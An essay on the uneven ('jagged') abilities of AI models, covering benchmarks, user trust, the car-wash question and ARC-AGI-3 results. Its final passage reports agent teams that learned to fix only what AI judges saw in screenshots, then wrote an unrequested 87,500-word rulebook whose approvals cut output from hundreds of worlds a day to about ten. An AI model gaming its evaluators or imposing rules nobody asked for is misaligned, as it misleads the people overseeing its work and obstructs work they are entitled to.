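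The average range across functions was 9.44 points for people and 45.27 points for models. For each function, the range seems to be the distance between the best and worst of the three human groups, or between the best and worst of the 18 models. The figures show that models differ from one another more than the human groups do, not that a typical model's abilities are more uneven than a typical person's. Even the comparison between models and groups is unfair, because averaging over twelve people hides most of the differences between individuals, and the models ranged from small, cheap ones to the strongest of 2025.

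Other results from AwarenessBench say more about the shape of a profile. The best model outscored all three human groups on nine functions, which shows how far some abilities had come. The median model, however, fell well behind even the lowest human group in self-awareness and in metacognition, which means thinking about one's own thinking. (The paper's account of the median model's strengths is harder to rely on. It says that this model beat the best human group by 26.9 per cent in social awareness, but also that it beat people on only one function, which belongs to a different category.)

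Two functions got worse as overall scores rose: listing which of a problem's conditions the model had actually used to solve it, and giving consistent answers about itself. Li and colleagues tested the second by asking the model questions such as its favourite ice cream flavour ten times each. Inconsistency of this kind is a minor defect in a computer program, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that every ability rises with the rest, and a single overall score would not have shown it.

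### What people expect of a machine

People who use language models can't see these profiles, so they have to guess from a few answers what else a model can do. The best-known evidence of how those guesses turn out is the 2023 experiment with consultants that introduced the term "jagged technological frontier".

The experiment involved 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. One set of 18 tasks lay inside the frontier, where the AI did well. They came from a realistic product-development project and included coming up with ideas for a new shoe and writing the marketing text. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2 per cent more of these tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 per cent faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better.

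Another task also looked like ordinary consulting work but lay outside the frontier. The consultants had to recommend a strategy for a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the right answer depended on details in the notes. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. The AI was very good at most of their work, and these skilled professionals did not notice that it was bad at this task.

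The 19-point difference does not measure how often this happens in real work, because the researchers chose the task so that GPT-4 would do badly on it. Today's models might well solve it. The experiment does show that people can fail to notice when they cross the boundary, even in their own profession.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan looked more closely at the guesses people make in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. For each one, a person saw how a respondent had answered one question and said whether this changed their mind about how the respondent would do on another. The judgements were regular enough for the researchers to train a program to predict them. They then asked which models would do best if people used each model only where they expected it to succeed.

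When mistakes did a lot of harm, the larger and more capable models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. A weak model soon gives a bad answer, and people stop relying on it. A strong model answers hard questions well, so people rely on it for other questions too, including some that it gets wrong. The result depends on the model's accuracy on the questions people give it, which can fall even as its accuracy on all questions rises. Suppose people ask a weak model 100 questions and it gets 95 right, and they ask a strong model 1,000 questions and it gets 900 right. If each mistake does as much harm as ten correct answers do good, the weak model's 5 mistakes cancel out 50 of its 95 correct answers, so it still does more good than harm. The strong model's 100 mistakes do as much harm as 1,000 correct answers do good, and it gave only 900, so it does more harm than good.

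Dreyfuss and Raux proposed a more specific explanation in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), which is that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for humans. They therefore take failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence that the AI is bad at everything, and success at a task humans find hard as strong evidence that it is good at everything. In laboratory experiments, this habit distorted people's beliefs about an AI's performance and could lead to poor decisions about when to use it.

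They also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Some of its wrong answers were further than others from what a person would have said. Those answers were no more informative about how good the chatbot was, but users lost more trust after seeing them and used the chatbot less. So the same habit can make people rely on AI too much or too little, depending on which answers they see first.

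Inferring skill at easy tasks from skill at hard ones works for people because they have similar ability profiles, so what is difficult for one person is usually difficult for another. A general factor across models can't establish that machines share the human profile. People make the prediction behind the smarter-human picture many times a day, even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

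### Using a tool whose gaps are invisible

People who gave up this habit would still have a problem, because they would not know where the gaps were. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out what a sensible user should do then. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, begins with a bridge that has spans of two lengths in equal number, short ones of 2 metres and long ones of 8. The long spans are dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But somebody walking across spends only 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

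$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

If an average span of up to 6 metres is safe enough, the bridge passes by the engineer's average but fails by the walker's. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

In the full model, the possible questions lie along a line, and the AI knows the answers at points scattered randomly along it. Between two known points, it has to guess from the answers on either side. If the points are a distance $X$ apart and the question lies a distance $d$ from one of them, the expected squared error is

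$$\frac{d(X-d)}{X}$$

This error is zero at a known point, largest halfway between two known points, and $X/6$ on average. If there are $\lambda$ known points per unit of length, the average gap is $1/\lambda$. But a question is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, so the gap it lands in averages $2/\lambda$, and the average error is $1/(3\lambda)$. A user who assumed the average gap, $1/\lambda$, would expect half as much error.

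Let $q$ be the amount of error at which using the AI becomes no better than doing without it. A user who can't see the gaps should adopt the AI only if $q$ is at least $1/(3\lambda)$. Below that threshold, a somewhat better AI doesn't benefit such a user, because they still shouldn't use it. A user who can see the gaps does much better, because they can rely on the AI near the known points and do the other work themselves. At the threshold, where a user who can't see the gaps gains nothing by adopting the AI, Gans's formula gives a user who sees them perfectly about a third of the benefit of an AI that never makes mistakes. Information about where a model is reliable can therefore help users a lot even if the model doesn't improve.

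A denser set of known points shrinks all the gaps in proportion. If the bridge had twice as many supports, its spans would be 1 and 4 metres long, and the walker would still spend 80 per cent of the distance on the long ones. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. But the proportions stay the same because the model assumes that new knowledge is as randomly placed as the old, so we can't infer from this result whether real developers will leave the longest gaps open.

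The model also assumes that questions arrive evenly along the line, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Real training data is densest for the subjects that people write and ask about most, so a user with ordinary questions may run into fewer long gaps than the inspection paradox implies, though a user with an unusual problem would run into more.

Gans's blind user, however, knows that they can't see the gaps in the AI's abilities, and allows for this. The consultants had no reason to think that the strategy task was riskier than the others. People who judge an AI by what humans find hard assume that its gaps match ours. They may trust it with a task it is likely to get wrong because a person could do it, and avoid using it for one it would probably get right because a person would fail.

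A user can replace that map by trying the AI on many tasks and remembering where it failed. Gans shows that this takes even the cleverest user a long time when tasks can differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly from one task to the next. Prunty and colleagues add that people's judgements of what AI can do quickly become outdated, so a user who has learned where one model fails may find that the next one fails elsewhere.

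## What a failure on a simple task shows

A language model that gets an easy question wrong may lack an ability that nearly everyone has. But the test may also have kept the model from showing an ability it does have, or the model may work so differently from us that the question isn't easy for it. People tend to assume the first explanation, as users of the parenting chatbot did when they lost trust in it because its answers were unlike a person's.

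What a failure means for the smarter-human picture depends on why the machine failed. If the test is at fault, tasks that are easy for us may still be easy for the machine. If the machine lacks an ability, that expectation is false for this machine, though more training might make it true. If the machine works differently from us, it will probably fail in other places too, and our own sense of difficulty won't help us find them.

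### Competence and performance

Psychologists face the same problem when they study infants and animals. They distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how much of that ability shows on a given occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. In one of his examples, babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. They might simply have poor control of their hands, so researchers instead had them watch puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

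A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised by people. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that AI researchers use the distinction in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that does well really has the ability, but when a model does badly, they rarely ask whether something else got in the way. Millière and Rathkopf see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, or judging models by human standards without good reason. They describe two forms of it.

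The first, "auxiliary oversight", is to treat every failure as proof of a missing ability. One study found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences. Another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

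The second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's success because its method was unlike a human's. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how well it carries over to new cases, which counts against any method that breaks down just outside familiar ones. A model that had learned a general way of adding could add, even if its way differed from ours, but one that had memorised an enormous table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

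### Pictures that fool machines

Some of the strangest errors come from programs that label pictures. Changing an image so slightly that no person would notice can make the program give it an absurd label. Firestone mentions a daisy that a program labeled "jaguar". Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples.

Critics concluded that the programs had never understood the pictures. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared these systems to a "Potemkin village", a façade that works well on natural images but is exposed by unusual ones. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the technology, thought that people who said such systems had learned concepts were reading too much into the systems' successes.

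Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who quote both criticisms, disagree. They rely on a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and others, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, whose experiments indicate that the alterations change something real in the image that people can't see but the programs respond to consistently. On this view, the program responds reasonably but by an alien process. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence against human intelligence. One absurd mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, reveals a blind spot, but it would show that the system is far less intelligent than we are only if intelligence were a single quantity.

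The comparison with illusions is a good argument against dismissing a whole system over one mistake, but it helps less in judging what the mistake shows about the particular ability. When an illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, a person can measure them and will accept the result, while a program that only labels pictures has no way to check its label.

A feature can also be real but the wrong one to rely on. Suppose nearly every photograph of a cow in the training data also shows grass. Grass predicts cows in those photographs, so a program that looks for grass is responding consistently to something in the image, but it will miss a cow on a beach. Such an error has a good explanation, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, but the critics are right that the program hasn't learned what a cow is.

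### Four checks

One way to tell the explanations apart is to change the conditions and see whether the error persists. The easiest check is to reword the question. If the error disappears and the new wording doesn't give the answer away, the model probably had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it.

Another check is to give a model more time to think. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can go over a problem a variable number of times before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few passes it favoured "jars". After more passes it favoured "glow sticks", so its early answer was poor evidence of what it could work out.

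Results obtained with tools need more careful interpretation, because a tool can either remove an obstacle or supply the missing ability. Pen and paper help a good mathematician show what she can do, but using a calculator doesn't show that someone can do long division.

People should take the same test as the AI, with the same amount of help, and their actual scores should be the standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do.

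### Counting letters

In 2024 chatbots became notorious for miscounting the letters in ordinary words, such as the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is tokenisation. Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into chunks called tokens, often whole words or parts of words, and replaces each chunk with a number. "Strawberry" might become three numbers, for "str", "aw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't show that the chunk contains two r's, so the model has to learn the chunk's spelling from elsewhere. Asking the model to count the letters is like asking someone who speaks fluent English but has never learned to read it.

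Models have been bad at counting as well as spelling. Millière and Rathkopf show how this complicated a dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues had found that models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) The models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the order of the alphabet, which the pair took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, so a model could understand the analogy and still miscount. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

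The letter-counting error mostly disappears under the checks. Putting spaces between the letters usually gives each one its own token. A model that reasons before it answers can spell the word out first, and a model that can run code can count the letters with a one-line program. The strongest systems therefore seldom fail the famous examples now, although companies have also had a strong incentive to train on them. When a program does the counting, a right answer shows what the whole system can do but is little evidence of what the model can do alone. The original error was mainly due to the form in which the model received the word, and it was never good evidence of general stupidity.

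### Walking to the car wash

Failure on the car-wash question is harder to excuse, because everything a model needs is in plain words. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that only five of the 53 models Opper tested were right in every repeated trial.

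Li and colleagues wanted to know what the answer depends on. They took seven models whose files anyone can download, which let them read off the probability of each answer. Their score for a car wash at distance $d$ was

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

so a positive score favours walking. The basic question put the car wash 100 metres away, and Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

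If a model treated the car's presence as essential, it would favour driving to the car wash about equally strongly at every distance. None of the seven showed that pattern. The car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop scores, only from a lower starting point:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a roughly constant negative number. The purpose of the trip pushed the model towards driving, but distance still affected its choice as if the car were optional. Six of the seven models favoured walking 100 metres to the car wash in all six wordings of the question. They switched to driving only at longer distances, with switching points between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

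The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, but for much the same reasons. At 10 metres it scored +0.9 for the coffee shop and −2.1 for the car wash, which makes driving to the car wash about eight times as likely as walking. Its smaller relative GPT-OSS-20B scored +4.6 and +2.7, which makes walking to the car wash about 15 times as likely as driving. The purpose of the trip lowered the larger model's score by 3.0 and the smaller one's by 1.9. The smaller model's score started so high that a reduction of 3.0 would still have left it favouring walking. The larger model got the question right largely because it favoured walking less, whatever the destination.

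Li and colleagues compared the weight of the two cues directly by replacing one phrase at a time and measuring how far the score moved. They changed either the distance, to 100 kilometres, or the purpose, from washing the car to buying a coffee. In the six models that failed, the distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much effect as the purpose. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home", the ratio was between 1.2 and 19. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the replacement, Li and colleagues treat it only as a sign that distance mattered more, and they base their argument on the curves.

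A right answer can also mislead. A model might say "drive" because it has noticed that the car must be there, or because it recommends driving whenever it is in doubt. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a tiny edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. They then measured

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often a model respects the requirement when it applies, and $p_R$ is how often it makes the same choice when the requirement is gone. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect $p_A$ of 100 per cent, but its $p_R$ was 18 per cent, so $S$ was 82 points. Human raters reached about 87 points, and only one of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did slightly better. (The raters' figure is flattering, because their ratings had also decided which scenarios to keep.)

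The original weakness remained in July 2026, though not in every model. In scenarios where something has to be physically present, as the car does, GPT-5.4 accounted for the requirement 47 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. The viral question may have been in some of these models' training data, but that would not easily explain success on new scenarios with the same structure.

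The six failing models got all six versions of the question wrong, so simple rewording doesn't remove the error. It is less clear whether extra thinking helps. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, which changed $S$ by little more than one point in either direction, but they didn't vary how long the models could think. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger effect on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a prompt that set out a structured way of reasoning, the model said "drive" in all 100 trials and mentioned each time that the car had to be at the car wash. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, like those used in commercial products, it was right in none of 20 trials with one version of the longer prompt and in 6 of 20 with another.

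Sonnet 4.6 evidently knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but the surrounding text determines whether it uses this knowledge in its answer. This could be called a failure of performance, though noticing an unstated requirement without a hint is also an ability, and the human raters showed that people have it. A model that says "walk" can therefore know everything relevant about cars and still lack the ability the question tests. Tools would not help much, because the model would have to notice the problem before looking anything up.

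### Numbers that don't matter

School arithmetic can also show whether a model is reacting to surface cues. Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, and 6 of the afternoon rolls have poppy seeds. The baker has made 70 rolls, and a solver who answers 64 has subtracted the 6 just because it was there. Several research groups have built tests by adding irrelevant details like the poppy seeds to ordinary problems. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites one such study, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), as evidence that a model can score well even when its reasoning is fragile.

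Wu and colleagues made the distraction more severe. In each of their 1,145 items, a user wants to do something impossible, such as carry water in a slotted spoon or fill up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and the request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined 54.8 per cent of the time, and eight of the models did so less than 30 per cent of the time. The models failed more often when an item contained a larger number of irrelevant figures. These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected items that a strong model had already failed.

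Some of the models recognised the trap but still did what the user asked. GLM-5.1 did this in 44 per cent of cases and avoided the trap in another 27.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues took answers of this sort from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact without the distracting task. More than 90 per cent of the new answers were right. They conclude that the models had the knowledge and that the task had suppressed it.

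That is convincing for these answers but hardly surprising, since they already mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues didn't run the same check on answers that didn't mention it, the more common kind of failure in ten of the 12 models. They found that telling models to check first whether a task is feasible greatly improved the scores of the two models they tried it on. But without matching tasks that are feasible, we can't tell whether the instruction made the models better at spotting impossible tasks or just more likely to object.

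Irrelevant details sometimes do little harm. When Li and colleagues added a useless clause to their scenarios, such as one about the couch's light gray cover, the accuracy of the ten models they tested changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Numbers may do more harm because a number in a problem is usually there for a reason. A solver who uses every number will usually be right, but will get the rolls problem wrong. More thinking might expose the mistake, but a calculator would not, because the mistake is in choosing what to calculate.

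If this explanation is right, the error comes from a shallow habit, much as the critics say. Pupils who have done hundreds of tidy exercises may well pick up the same habit, so it isn't obviously unhuman. Comparing pupils and models fairly would require pupils' scores on the same cluttered problems. Neither of these 2026 tests consists of ordinary sums, so they also don't show how often a current model would get the rolls wrong.

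### A puzzle one move from its solution

Outsiders can't inspect everything a commercial model learned from, so explanations of its blunders involve some guesswork. Bhatia avoided this by making all the training data for his small model himself. He generated a million randomly scrambled boards of the 15 puzzle, had a conventional program solve them, and trained the model on the solutions. When he tested it on 3,000 new boards, it solved all but two, and on 2,996 it played exactly the same moves as the program. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

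Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from its solution. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and lost. It also lost when he gave it a board that was already solved. The model had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

The failure comes from how the training boards were chosen. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so there is about a 72 per cent chance that a million random boards include none. The model had therefore practised almost entirely on hard boards, whereas a beginner starts with easy ones and works up.

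Yet every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from solved. Whenever the model solved a scrambled board, it made the right last move from such a position, but it failed when it started from one. So in one sense the error disappears with rewording, as it does when we put spaces between letters. One might say the model has the ability but can't show it in this format.

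The model's only job is to solve a board from its starting position, and its method breaks down on the boards that need the least work. It therefore falls short of the generality that Millière and Rathkopf ask for, however well it does on other boards. Extra thinking time and tools are irrelevant here because the model can only write down moves. A person who could solve scrambled boards would see the last move at once. The critics' description fits this case best, because anyone who had watched the model solve only scrambled boards would have wrongly said that it understood the puzzle.

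A large language model learns from far more varied material, so we can't assume that its blunders have the same cause. But nothing went wrong in Bhatia's training procedure, and it still produced a model that failed at a task very similar to one it did well. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this, but someone would first have to think of testing the model on them.

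## Whether the gaps are closing

Companies have had several years to find and repair the gaps in large language models, and the models have improved greatly. But if a model gets much better at mathematics and only slightly better at reading clocks, it comes closer to people on clocks while its abilities become less even. Whether the gaps are closing therefore depends on whether we compare the model with people or compare its abilities with each other.

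### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a single number for how uneven a model is. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, first measure how far the model's score on each task lies from the human average:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the average human score and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ. The rest of the formula clips extreme results. If $C$ is 3, a model that is 50 standard deviations above the human average at arithmetic counts as only 3 above, so one extreme score can't outweigh the others.

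The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i-\bar{z}')^2}$$

where $\bar{z}'$ is their average. A model that is equally far above people on every task has a $J$ of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two of Google's models and two tests. One test is AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition on which people averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its $z'$ is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99. The other test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles. People averaged 64.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.

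| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the difference between the scores. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its scores are closer together because it improved more on the task where the older model was weaker.

Two tasks prove very little, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to show how the method works. The tests also made a fall in $J$ likely. A perfect score would give a $z'$ of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had about five times as much room to improve on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both would have a $J$ of 0.47, whatever its real abilities. The human baselines also differ, since the mathematics scores come from strong competitors and the puzzle scores from a broader group. If we compared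 the models with ordinary adults in mathematics too, both would probably reach the ceiling of 3. $J$ would still fall, from 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.27 for the later model, but both models would look more uneven.

Clipping causes a bigger problem for studying superintelligence. Suppose a system is 4 standard deviations above people at negotiation and 40 above them at programming. With $C$ at 3, both scores become 3 and $J$ is 0. When every score is above the ceiling, the index can't distinguish an uneven system like this from an evenly superhuman one. A system with positive scores and a $J$ of 0 has no gaps below the human level on those tasks, but it may not resemble a smarter person.

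The index also doesn't measure a model's floor, the level it reaches even on its weakest abilities. In the example, the floor rose from −1.02 to 0.47. The floor can rise while a model becomes more uneven. If its scores went from 1 and −1 to 3 and 0.2, $J$ would rise from 1 to 1.4, but the model would no longer be worse than the average person at either task. Expecting a superintelligence to find our easy tasks easy is a prediction about its floor. Morris and colleagues also think of AGI as a floor of general ability with peaks above it.

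Any measured floor depends on which tests are included. Adding a test can lower the floor but never raise it, and researchers like to add tests that models fail. In March 2026, one new test lowered the measured floor of every leading model almost to zero.

### Puzzles designed to be easy for people

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the yearly contest scored 24.03 per cent in 2025 and 91.25 per cent in the results announced on 4 December 2026. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, adds that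 its system ran without internet access. Outside the contest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already reached 90.4 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, puts an AI system into a simple video game without telling it the rules or the goal, so the system has to explore, guess the goal and then achieve it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people given no instructions solved all 135 games, while the best model scored 0.37 per cent.

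The scoring is stricter than a simple count of games solved. On each level, the system's score is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the system took and $h$ is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If $h$ is 10 and the system needs 100 actions, it scores 1 per cent for that level and not 10. The organisers also planned to stop systems at about five times the human count, so a level that a system finished would earn at least 4 per cent. A total of 0.37 per cent would therefore mean that the model failed to finish nearly all of the test. It wasn't merely slow.

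The table gives the scores since then, in per cent. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, uses the standard harness to compare companies. The other column gives results with settings or software suited to one company's models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | |
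| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

The best standard score rose from 0.37 to 81.2 per cent in about nine months. In July, the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6's score of 7.8 per cent was scandalously low for a model that OpenAI said had trained a smaller model by itself. He also predicted that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they have come fairly close.

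Comparing 81.2 per cent with people's scores is harder. A system that earned this score by finishing every level equally efficiently would need only 11 per cent more actions than the human in the formula ($1/\sqrt{0.812} \approx 1.11$), who is the second-best of ten. Somebody who needed 25 per cent more actions than that human would score 64 per cent. Alberto says people reliably score above 90, which seems too high for ordinary players under this formula. Fable 5.2 may therefore already play more efficiently than many people do on their first attempt, although it probably fails some levels that they would eventually finish.

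The two columns differ mostly in memory. In July the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI reran the test with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were available to every customer and had not been developed for the test. He ruled out software that contained knowledge of the test.

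A harness that makes a model forget its plan after every move may hide some of its ability, since people don't forget theirs. Results with better memory are therefore relevant to what the whole system can do, but they aren't comparable with the earlier standard scores. Comparing March's 0.37 with December's 100 would exaggerate the progress. The standard scores may not be fully comparable with each other either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the standard harness let a model carry forward notes it chose to keep. If the July version let models keep less, some of the later rise came from the change in harness.

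### Whether the progress carries over

A rising score on one test may mean that models have become better at exploring unfamiliar situations in general, or that companies have trained them on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning and noted that the model translated some games into algebra, which no earlier model had done.

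Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private test that also uses interactive puzzles, showed a much smaller improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 than ARC-AGI-3 did. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 roughly tied with two other models on it. In a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a puzzle combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

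An earlier result suggested that a trick for one game may help little with another. With a harness that people had built for one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but 0 on an unfamiliar one. ARC-AGI-2, which was supposed to test general reasoning, no longer requires a large general model. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), tiny by current standards, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard after training from scratch.

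Training a model on puzzles similar to those in a test still closes a gap, just as a person who practises chess really does get better at chess. But if the model improves only on that kind of puzzle, each kind of gap has to be found and trained separately, and the score on a well-known test will overstate how much the model's weakest abilities in other areas have improved.

ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which tests the ability to create new ideas, for early 2027. Models will almost certainly score low at launch, because the designers look for tasks that current models fail. Low scores wouldn't erase the progress made on earlier tests. Rapid progress on successive tests doesn't show that few gaps remain either, because the tests cover only the gaps that people have chosen to measure.

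Clock reading is a useful check because it is an ordinary skill that children learn at school. In the Stanford survey from earlier in 2026, the best model misread about half of the clocks, while people misread about one in ten. One result can't show how fast the gap is closing, but it does show that a large gap remained. This gap ought to be easy to close, because a program can draw millions of clocks and label each with the correct time. Perhaps companies had more profitable things to train on. On Google DeepMind's November exam of elementary questions, the best model still made mistakes, though fairly rarely.

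A newer model can also be worse in some ways. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful than earlier models in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one user's impression, but a company can easily miss such a loss if it judges a model by the tests that have improved.

### Gaps of taste and judgement

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the word "jagged", wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, about giving a series of large projects to Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models. He judged it "almost" an AGI, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He said its jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made the gaps harder to describe.

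In one project, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading, and to make it fun. The first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, accurate but joyless. After he complained, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes but noticed none of them by itself. The finished site covers 35 major works. Mollick checked it himself and with other AIs and found no major errors.

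Mollick also asked for original research on entrepreneurship. Fable chose a question, found public data, and estimated that company registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything.

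The same habit had a stranger result in a project to build three-dimensional worlds, described in 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of Mollick's post. Teams of agents built 328 worlds in two days, but some were poor, and three teams had independently made a cyclone of animals. Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents took this to mean that a new version should beat the old one in a vote by AI judges on 12 screenshots, and teams soon learned to fix only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and added rules.

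By the next morning the agents had written a rulebook with 84 sections, which Mollick had not asked for. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words, because the agents added a rule for each new problem and never removed an old one. A world now had to pass three stages of approval, which took about a day, and output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. Mollick had Fable assemble another team to act as management consultants, and after their changes output rose back above 30 a day.

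People build bureaucracies like this too, and Mollick says that if doing so ruled out general intelligence, many of us would lack it. He also admits that the trouble began with his vague instruction. But all the critics and judges that Fable used looked for faults to repair, and none checked whether the project had become too long or repetitive, so Mollick had to do that himself. He considers knowing when your own work isn't good enough a large part of being an expert.

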